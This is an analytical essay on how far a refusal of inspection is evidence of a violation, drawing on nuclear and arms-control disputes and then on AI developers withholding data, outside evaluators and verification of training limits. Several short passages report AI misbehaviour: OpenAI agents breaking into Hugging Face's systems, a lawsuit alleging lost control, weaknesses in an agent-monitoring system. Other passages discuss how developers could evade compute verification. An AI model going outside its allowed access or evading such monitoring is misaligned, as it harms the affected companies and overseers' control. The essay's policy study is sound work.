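In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had, and American satellite images pointed to two places where it seemed to have hidden some of this waste.

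In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both places, outside its routine visits. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In March it announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision in June, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

The test proved that North Korea had built a bomb, but it didn't show what was at the two waste sites in 1993, and the agency never got the inspection it had requested. North Korea therefore meets the rule for later proof only loosely. The refusal was still strong evidence at the time, because the demand was narrow and arose from a discrepancy in North Korea's own account. If North Korea had been complying, it would have needed another explanation for the samples, and the waste was the obvious evidence to offer.

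For months in 2003, Iran put off letting inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran that belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company. An exiled opposition group had revealed the previous year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors wanted to know whether Iran had already tested centrifuges with uranium, which it would have had to declare. Iran denied it. When the inspectors took samples in August, they saw that Iran had considerably altered the building.

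In 2003 Iran delayed inspectors' sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The delay and renovation had been good evidence of an undeclared experiment but weaker evidence of a bomb programme, since a state that had only broken the reporting rules would also have wanted to hide the experiment. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency said that it had no evidence so far linking the undeclared work to nuclear weapons. It did not conclude until 2015 that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003.

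### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast.

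The treaty relied on satellites and gave neither side a right to inspect, so the Soviets had no inspectors to turn away and instead obstructed by giving a false explanation. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet negotiators said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty didn't restrict, and that nobody could judge whether it complied until it began to operate. Even critics of the Reagan administration's policy on violations found the space-tracking story unconvincing, given the radar's design and position.

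In 1985 the Soviets offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. A year later he agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and in October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a "clear violation".

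Shevardnadze claimed that Soviet leaders had needed four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues don't believe him. In November 1987 he had signed a memorandum on the position Soviet negotiators should take about the radar, and the Politburo had approved the project before he and Gorbachev took office.

American officials had also feared that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defence, but the admission didn't confirm this. Most former Soviet officials say it was meant to close a gap in early warning. They say that planners rejected a legal site at Norilsk because building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive, and that Moscow expected Washington to see the Krasnoyarsk site as a technical breach. The CIA also concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and that it filled the last gap in Soviet coverage. Some Pentagon officials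 thought the site was ideal for guiding a missile defence and dismissed the explanation about construction costs. Koch and colleagues think the real reason will probably never be known.

Satellites had already shown where the radar was, and the obstruction added little to that. It revealed even less about the radar's purpose, because the Soviets would have had to hide the breach whether they committed it to save money or to defend the whole country.

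Access didn't settle the matter either. In 1987, two years before they admitted the violation, the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors decided that the radar was for early warning and suited neither space tracking nor missile defence, but that it was too unfinished to count as a violation. Koch and colleagues reject that last conclusion, because the treaty's negotiators had wanted to catch such radars while they were still under construction.

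### Violators that inspectors missed

Some violators never appear in a list of refusals because nobody asked to see the right place. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no problem with it. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret enrichment programme. Inspectors learned its scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much wider searches.

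Libya also accepted routine inspections, which covered its small research reactor at Tajura. It had secretly bought centrifuges and drawings of a nuclear weapon from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had learned of the purchases, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government publicly gave up the programme that December.

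South Korea's violations were far smaller. Its scientists separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. The government disclosed the experiments in 2004, after it had accepted the Additional Protocol, which required a fuller declaration. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

Iraq and Libya let inspectors into the places they had declared and kept their illegal work elsewhere, so years of smooth visits revealed little about whether they were complying. Judged by their records of refusals, both would have looked cooperative.

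All three countries lower the likelihood ratio if we base it on how often violators obstruct inspectors over a decade, because they broke the rules for long periods without having to refuse anything important. But they provide almost no evidence of how often a violator refuses when inspectors demand access to the very building where it is cheating. The running example depends on this second rate, which is probably high, since a violator in that position can only refuse, clean up or hope that the inspectors miss something.

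### From the tally to a likelihood ratio

Among the eight resolved disputes, the odds that an obstructing state was a violator were 5 to 3. The likelihood ratio is these odds divided by the prior odds, the odds of a violation as they appeared before the states obstructed anything. Nobody recorded the prior odds, so the table gives the likelihood ratio for three possible estimates.

The proportion of violators depends on which cases we count, and there are two defensible ways to narrow the list. We could leave out North Korea in 1993, because nobody ever inspected the waste sites, and the Soviet radar, because the Soviet Union had no duty to admit anyone. That leaves three violators and three compliant states. Or we could leave out the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri, because China and North Korea let the Americans in within months. That leaves five violators and one compliant state.

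| Chance of a violation before the obstruction | Ratio with 3 violators and 3 compliant | Ratio with all 8 disputes | Ratio with 5 violators and 1 compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 33% | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.7 | 5 |

The ratios range from 1, which is no evidence, to 20, which is nearly conclusive. The top row probably uses too low a prior, since the accusers in these disputes usually had satellite images, samples or other intelligence before they demanded anything. If the chance of a violation was already between a third and a half, all eight disputes together imply a ratio between about 1.7 and 3.3. I would guess a ratio of 2 or 3 for a typical refusal by a state under suspicion. At 3, a refusal raises a 20% suspicion to 43%, well short of what Rice's argument required.

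The share of guilty obstructers also depends on how well the accuser chooses whom to ask. If it makes demands only of states that are already 60% likely to be violators, the same ratio of 3 means 82% of those that obstruct will be guilty. That figure doesn't apply to a country that had aroused little suspicion before it refused.

### Refusals that nobody resolved

The tally leaves out disputes that ended without an answer, and compliant states may be more common among them. A hidden reactor can be discovered after a change of government, as happened in Syria. If the building at Dair Alzour really had been a missile site, the new government would have had much less to show the inspectors, and the dispute might never have been resolved. Few accusers make the effort needed to establish that they were wrong. The three compliant cases in the table were established through an invasion, a highly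 publicised search and a visit that took months to negotiate.

Suppose that half of all obstructions by violators are eventually resolved, but only a fifth of those by compliant states are. Five resolved cases involving violators and three involving compliant states would then represent 10 violators and 15 compliant states. The true share of violators among obstructing states would be 40% instead of 63%. With a prior probability of violation of one third, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.3.

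The bias could also run the other way, because a violator may destroy the evidence so well that nobody ever finds it. Syria almost managed this at Dair Alzour. But a violator has to hide buildings, materials, records and the people who worked on them for as long as anyone is looking, while a compliant state only has to refuse inspectors entry.

Historians also introduce bias when they choose which disputes to study. Koch and colleagues studied four cases, all involving violations: the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq, North Korea and Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. They concede that the sample may be skewed, but reply that arms control agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. Violations may well be common, but a sample without compliant refusers can't show how often compliant parties refuse inspections, and the likelihood ratio depends mostly on that rate.

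Their study also concludes that authoritarian governments are more likely to violate agreements, partly because they are secretive and unaccountable. If so, the fact that a government is authoritarian should raise the prior probability that it is violating one. But secretive governments also keep inspectors out when they have nothing illegal to hide, which makes their refusals less informative. Every country in the table had an authoritarian government at the time of the dispute, so the table can't show what a refusal by a democracy would mean.

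The disputes aren't independent either. Ten rows cover only six countries, counting Russia with the Soviet Union, and one dispute affects how people interpret the next. Iraq's early concealment, for example, affected how people interpreted its later conduct.

The answer also depends on what counts as a violation. The tally counts states that had what their accusers alleged. If we instead count states that were breaking any part of the agreement in question, we add Iraq after 1995, because of its missiles, and North Korea in 1998, because it had still not accounted for its plutonium. Seven of the eight states are then violators, all except China.

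This larger share doesn't make obstruction stronger evidence, because the prior probability is higher too. Many more states break some rule than hide a weapons programme. A board deciding whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement can reasonably use the broader count. But a government considering an invasion over suspected weapons stockpiles needs the narrower count, in which three of the eight states that obstructed inspectors had none.

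## What does it show when an AI developer withholds data?

AI developers already choose what to show regulators, outside researchers and the public. No treaty limits how large an AI system anyone may train, so no developer has yet turned away an inspector sent to enforce one. Under such a treaty, developers would have much the same reasons to withhold data as they do now.

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so many proposals would limit the computation in a single training run. A verifier checking that nobody had exceeded the limit could ask for five kinds of evidence.

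| Evidence | What a verifier could check | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | That the declared chips match those the developer bought | Rivals and hostile states could learn its capacity and bottlenecks |
| Computing logs | How much computation each run used | Rivals could learn the pace of its experiments and guess its next release |
| Training code | That the logs describe the training that took place | Rivals could copy its methods |
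| Model weights | That the finished model came from the declared run | Thieves could run the model themselves and remove its safeguards |
| Test results | What the model can do | Attackers could learn its weak points, and litigants what the developer knew |

Thieves can also target the verifier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A verifier that held several companies' weights would be a much more attractive target.

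### What rivals could copy

In the economic model in Wagenhofer's *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (1990), as in the models that Smith describes, a company may hide its best news as well as its worst, because good news may prompt a rival to harm it.

Suppose a developer's training method is worth 0, 6 or 10, each equally likely, and that showing the best method loses its owner 6 because rivals copy it. If only the developer with the method worth 6 shows it, observers value a silent developer at 5, the average of 0 and 10. The best developer would keep only 4 by showing its method, so it stays silent, as does the worst. An observer who assumed the worst about silence would therefore value the best developer at 0.

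*Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) found that the threat of competition can also make a company more open. If rivals are likely to enter its market anyway, a company with poor prospects has reason to reveal them to deter entry. Silence then suggests good prospects, so a company that has them can't hide them by saying nothing and may as well tell investors. For an AI developer, the excuse of protecting a method is therefore weaker if rivals already know the method or expect to find it soon.

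A developer with an unusually efficient method might train a surprisingly capable model without exceeding a limit on computation. Observers would suspect the developer of cheating, and the best evidence that it hadn't would be the method, which is also its most valuable secret.

In both models, rivals hear whatever the company tells investors. An inspector can keep data confidential, so a developer that cites competition as its reason for withholding data is also implying that the inspector might not do so.

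### Ten developers

Suppose two of ten developers have broken a limit on training, and a verifier asks all ten for their training code. Both violators refuse, and so do four of the eight compliant developers. A refuser then has a 33% chance of being a violator, up from 20% before the request. If the verifier asks only for computing logs, both violators still refuse but only one compliant developer does, so a refuser has a 67% chance of being a violator. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a violator is to refuse than a compliant developer, rises from 2 to 8 because three compliant developers who withheld their code share their logs.

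The 67% figure holds only if violators can't produce clean logs. If one of them did its illegal training on chips that nobody knew about, it could hand over accurate logs from its declared chips. That would leave one violator and one compliant developer refusing, so the chance that a refuser is a violator would fall to 50%, and one of the eight developers that cooperated would be a violator. A demand for logs therefore works best alongside a reliable chip inventory.

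Developers with the most valuable secrets may also be the most likely to violate a limit on computation, because the companies closest to the limit tend to have the most advanced methods and the most chips to cheat with. The table is based on the assumption that developers with valuable secrets always refuse to show their code. In the middle column, violators are equally common among developers with and without such secrets. In the right-hand column, both violators have valuable secrets.

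| | Guilt unrelated to secrets | Both violators have valuable secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with valuable secrets | 5, of which 1 is a violator | 6, of which 2 are violators |
| Chance that one of them is a violator, before any demand | 20% | 33% |
| Chance after it refuses to show code | 20% | 33% |
| Chance after it refuses to show logs | 50% | 67% |

A refusal to show code should not change what observers believe about these developers, just as with the parties whose secrets ruled out any inspection. Observers who started at 33% because of the kind of company it is, and raised that figure when it refused, would be counting the same fact twice. A refusal to show logs is informative in both columns, with a likelihood ratio of 4 among these developers. Asking only for logs is therefore useful even if nobody knows whether secrets and guilt are correlated.

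### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information they might make public. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. This was still the latest edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

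The fall exaggerates how much companies changed, because the index added new companies and replaced or toughened many of its items. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Developers were least open about training data and training computation, and anyone verifying limits on training would most need to know the computation.

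Withholding training code is so common that we can infer almost nothing about a particular company from it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that most models are released without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

The scores seem to depend heavily on who a company's customers are. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, since no common pressure pushes them the same way.

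The researchers also asked companies to submit their own transparency reports. Seven did, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Those six included the three lowest scorers, but also Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had published almost everything that OpenAI disclosed and more. Not submitting a report was therefore a poor guide to how much a company disclosed elsewhere.

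### Europe starts asking

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Most other large Western developers signed, although xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

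Meta was still bound by the Act after refusing to sign, and a company that complied could share Kaplan's objections. Signing was also a weak signal of openness. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher on transparency than other companies. The French developer Mistral signed, but its score fell by 37 points that year, while Meta's fell by 29.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall one, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules and to refusing to provide information, so a violator can't count on a smaller fine for refusing.

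The Commission sent its first requests that month, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. They are probably not optional despite the title, since there are fines for refusing.

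The Commission sent one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluations. It hasn't named the recipients, but they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. These companies may have feared copyright lawsuits like the one over Anthropic's use of books, which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in 2025. But a small company may simply not have prepared the summary, so its earlier silence is weaker evidence of a copyright violation than a refusal to answer a formal request would be.

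By October the Commission was reviewing replies, according to the news site Arab48, which noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken any rule.

An earlier episode shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has refused. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about its own such model, Mythos, without granting access. A spokesman avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic wasn't keeping all governments out, since it had already let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos.

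### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to using outside auditors.

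On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrow categories of information from them. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic said that details of its computing and training could help attackers or were commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

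OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat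 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

Anthropic, a close competitor that presumably has equally valuable secrets, accepted wider access than OpenAI did. That makes OpenAI's terms look somewhat worse, because it suggests that a developer with nothing to hide could have accepted wider access too. But OpenAI's terms aren't narrower in every way, since its assessors can see source code and training data when their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution, because California sued it that same week, alleging 80 incidents in which it lost control of its systems. Its limits on access are good evidence that it has so far delivered less than it pledged, but only weak evidence of a particular hidden danger.

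Outside reviewers can also report whether the information they had to leave out mattered. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a pilot assessment early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can largely ignore those omissions, though this assurance doesn't cover anything METR never saw.

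Developers that granted access have received some unwelcome findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support it. In October, after the pledges, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The test had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. No results have yet been published from the four assessments that OpenAI announced in November.

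### Has secrecy gone with worse conduct?

We can't tell from the evidence whether more secretive developers behave worse. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best-documented incidents of 2026, yet both scored in the middle of the transparency index. IBM scored highest, but its models aren't among the most powerful, so it has had fewer chances to cause that kind of incident.

Openness also affects which failures we hear about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had generated roughly 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Suppose two developers each have ten such lapses, and one reports eight while the other reports two. Counting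 reported lapses would make the more open developer look four times worse.

Safety rankings don't solve this problem. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ in its latest index and accused four of weakening earlier commitments. But such rankings partly reward companies for publishing information, so a secretive company loses marks whether or not it behaves badly.

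To compare open and secretive developers fairly, outsiders would have to investigate both in the same way. METR's pilot covered only companies that agreed to take part. California's lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to release records it didn't choose to publish, but no court has tested the state's claims yet, and evidence from one company wouldn't be enough to establish a pattern.

### When governments are involved

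Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance to a joint body. He observes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checked how the chips were connected and how heavily they were used might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with military sites. It gives a compliant government a reason to refuse monitoring even if its companies would accept it.

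An observer has to ask who decided to refuse. A government may turn monitors away to protect a company's trade secrets, without knowing whether the company has kept to the limit. A company may refuse because its government ordered it to, perhaps to protect military work in the same building.

Suppose observers think a country is 20% likely to be cheating, and that each of its developers is twice as likely to refuse inspection if it is (a likelihood ratio of 2). If three developers refuse for separate reasons, the ratios multiply to 8, and the chance of cheating rises to 67%. If all three are obeying one government order, their refusals count as one, and the chance rises only to 33%.

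Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore other information isn't enough, because an adversary could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal a laboratory's schedule when combined with satellite images and hiring records.

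Without such separation, Daley expects states to restrict access for fear of spying. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which leads to demands for still more access. Better monitoring technology can make this worse because it also reveals more secrets. He concedes that nobody knows whether filterability can work against a hostile state.

Governments may also want to conceal how close the competition is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model rivals that can move faster by neglecting safety, at the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. Learning that they are nearly level gives the rivals more reason to take risks, while learning that they are far apart gives them less. The overall effect of openness depends partly on how much a small lead matters. A compliant state could therefore have a safety reason to withhold its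 test results, but that would be a poor excuse for refusing to confirm merely that its training runs stayed below a limit.

### Checks that reveal less

One technical approach would let a developer prove how it trained a model without publishing the code. The developer gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of its complete training record. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the record but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The verifier then picks some segments of the training at random, reruns them in a secure room at the developer's site, and takes away only the result.

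If a developer has falsified 5% of the segments, a check of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one false segment, and a check of 60 has a 95% chance. But repeating the training on different chips can give slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to allow a margin of error, which a dishonest developer may exploit. The method also can't detect training on chips outside the record.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining six largely independent methods in case some fail. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but much of the hardware still needs development. Daley also cites recent work that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six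 limited verification tasks, though a working system for two rival states would require much more.

A purely mathematical proof could reveal even less, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 10 million weights. The largest models have many thousands of times more weights and train for a great many steps.

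Earlier arms control could rely on simpler measurements, such as the neutron readings inspectors used to identify banned missiles under the 1987 missile treaty. AI verification has no comparable independent measurement, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Power use and chip purchases provide some physical evidence, but they can't show what a model will do.

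If these checks worked, refusals would be more informative. In the example with ten developers, all four compliant refusers might cooperate if there were a private way to check training code, leaving only the two violators refusing. A developer can reasonably worry that an unproven device will leak its secrets or wrongly flag it as a violator. Refusing such a device is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation than refusing one that independent experts have tried and failed to break.

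Developers may also be willing to share data only if their rivals do the same. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make binding promises to reveal information if the others make suitable promises too. Under certain conditions, this lets them reach efficient agreements that private information would otherwise prevent. The agents are computer programs that can read one another's commitments, and companies and governments have no equally reliable way to bind themselves. A treaty could approximate this by having a trusted body collect every developer's logs and open none until all had arrived. A compliant developer could refuse to go first without arousing much suspicion, but it would have less excuse for refusing a simultaneous exchange.

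## How much weight should a decision-maker give a refusal?

When an AI developer refuses a regulator's request for computing logs, the regulator has to decide what to do next, as the IAEA's Board does when a state turns inspectors away. The likelihood ratio determines how much the refusal should raise suspicion, but the level of suspicion that justifies acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

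### How sure is sure enough?

A decider can wrongly find a violation, at a cost W, or miss a real one, at a cost M. If the probability of a violation is p, a finding has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and making no finding has an expected cost of pM. A finding is the better choice when

p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful finding is four times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold is 80%. In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Seidmann and Stein (2000) similarly assume that the standard of proof in criminal trials balances the harm of convicting the innocent against the harm of acquitting the guilty.

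A decision-maker who starts at a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and must reach 80% (odds of 4 to 1) needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 16. A refusal with a ratio of 9 raises the probability only to 69%, so the decision-maker also needs independent evidence with a ratio of about 1.8.

| Cost of a wrongful finding, relative to a missed one | Threshold | Total ratio needed from a 20% prior | Other evidence needed if the refusal is worth 9 | Other evidence needed if it is worth 3 |
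|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 4 | None | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 80% | 16 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 36 | 4 | 12 |

The last column is probably more realistic for states, since past disputes suggested a ratio of 2 or 3 for a typical refusal. With a ratio that low, most of the evidence against a state has to come from something other than its refusal.

The threshold also depends on what follows a finding. If a wrongful finding leads only to extra inspections, it does little harm and 69% may be plenty, but 69% is far too low if the finding leads to an invasion.

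### Combining a refusal with other evidence

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, apart from their shared connection to guilt. Suppose that 90% of violators and 10% of compliant parties both refuse inspection and post heavy guards, and the rest do neither. Each sign alone has a ratio of 9, and the two together still have a ratio of 9, not 81. A compliant party with a secret military base would show both signs for the same reason.

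A decision-maker can also count the same intelligence twice, once when it prompts the demand for an inspection and again after the refusal. Suppose a violation seemed 11% likely until an informant's tip, with a likelihood ratio of 2, raised the probability to 20%. The accuser demanded an inspection because of the tip, and the party's refusal raised the probability to 69%. If the accuser then presents the tip as further evidence, a careless decision-maker will double the odds again and reach 82%, just above the 80% threshold. To avoid this, the decision-maker should ask what the accuser knew before demanding the inspection, and start from the probability without that information.

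Outside reports can also change what silence means. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, model a manager who may or may not know what her company is worth and can stay silent either way. Investors also see a news report that may be accurate or meaningless. The report's accuracy is initially unrelated to whether the manager knows the value, but once she stays silent, investors' beliefs about one affect their beliefs about the other. If the news is bad, she may be silent because she knows it is true, so investors become more confident both that the report is accurate and that she is informed. They trust good news less, because a manager who knew it to be true would have said so, and a silent company's share price can therefore fall as the news about it improves.

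The same thing can happen with inspections. Suppose an intelligence source is reliable half the time, and the other half it accuses parties at random, with a 20% chance of accusing any given party. A party refuses an inspection without knowing what the source reported, and the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9.

| What the source reports | Chance the source is reliable, before and after the refusal | Chance of a violation, before and after the refusal |
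|---|---|---|
| A violation | 50%, then 78% | 60%, then 93% |
| No violation | 50%, then 28% | 10%, then 50% |

An analyst could double count here too, by upgrading the source to 78% reliable because of the refusal, giving its accusation more weight, and then adding the refusal as separate evidence. That would produce a probability of 98% instead of 93%.

The weight a refusal deserves also depends on its timing. Libgober and colleagues find that when the manager sees the report before she decides whether to disclose, unfavourable news encourages disclosure and favourable news discourages it. Silence is therefore a worse sign after a public accusation that a party could easily rebut than before it.

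### Announcing a presumption in advance

A decision-maker can announce in advance that it will treat every refusal as a violation, rather than judge each one afterwards. This gives compliant parties a reason to accept inspection, but only if they would lose less from being inspected than from being presumed guilty.

In the running example, the harm of being presumed guilty is again 1. If the harm of openness ranges from 0 to 0.8 among the 80 compliant parties, all of them open up and only the 20 violators refuse, so the presumption is correct every time. Announcing this presumption helps because a milder reading of refusals could also have proved correct, and parties need to know which reading to expect.

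If the costs run from 0 to 2, half of the compliant parties still refuse. The decider catches 20 violators but wrongly finds against 40 innocent parties. If each wrongful finding is a loss of 4 and each missed violation a loss of 1, the presumption produces a total loss of 160. If the decider judged refusals afterwards instead, a refuser would be 22% likely to be guilty, so the decider would make no finding and miss all 20 violators, for a total loss of 20.

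In the first case, the decider is willing to do what it announced. In the second, it has to find against parties it thinks are probably innocent, so it needs a way to bind itself. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, identify conditions under which the decider gains nothing by binding itself. These are that parties can withhold evidence but not fake it, disclosure is free, every party wants the highest reward it can get, the decider wants to give each party what it deserves, and a party that would do equally well by withholding evidence discloses everything.

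Hart, Kremer and Perry's 2015 working paper illustrates this with a dean who wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half of the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with good evidence show it and get 90. The others say nothing and get 50, their average value. The dean could draw out the bad evidence only by promising to pay more for it than for silence. The worst professors would then get more than those without evidence, which is further from what the two groups are worth than paying both 50.

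A promise can help if the parties want different things. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of professor, one without evidence who is worth 60 and one with bad evidence who is worth 30. The second kind wants a salary near 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without a promise, the second kind hides the evidence and everyone gets 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, the second kind shows the evidence, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean must then keep the promise and overpay the first kind by 15.

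Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence, because the ordinary reading of silence is already the best policy. That conclusion doesn't fully apply to inspections. Openness often has drawbacks, and the model treats the number of guilty parties as fixed, but a binding promise to punish refusals can deter some parties from cheating.

### Would a right to refuse help the innocent?

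American criminal law generally forbids juries to treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt. Two centuries ago, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected to the right to silence because he thought only the guilty want it. Seidmann and Stein reply that the right can also protect innocent suspects who never use it.

In one model of the right to silence, a guilty suspect doesn't know what evidence the police have. If jurors hold silence against him, he invents an innocent story and hopes that nothing contradicts it. Jurors expect this, so they discount every story that nobody can confirm, including the true ones. If four guilty suspects and one innocent suspect give the same unconfirmed alibi, jurors should think each suspect's alibi only 20% likely to be true. With a right to silence, the four guilty suspects may prefer to say nothing, because silence gives the police nothing to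 disprove. If they do, jurors can believe the innocent suspect's alibi.

The right helps the innocent in this way only when the other evidence is moderately strong. If it is weak, jurors acquit innocent suspects anyway, so Bentham is correct. If it is strong, jurors would convict even a silent suspect, so a guilty suspect does better to confess in return for a slightly shorter sentence. The standard of proof must also be high, or silence would protect the guilty too little.

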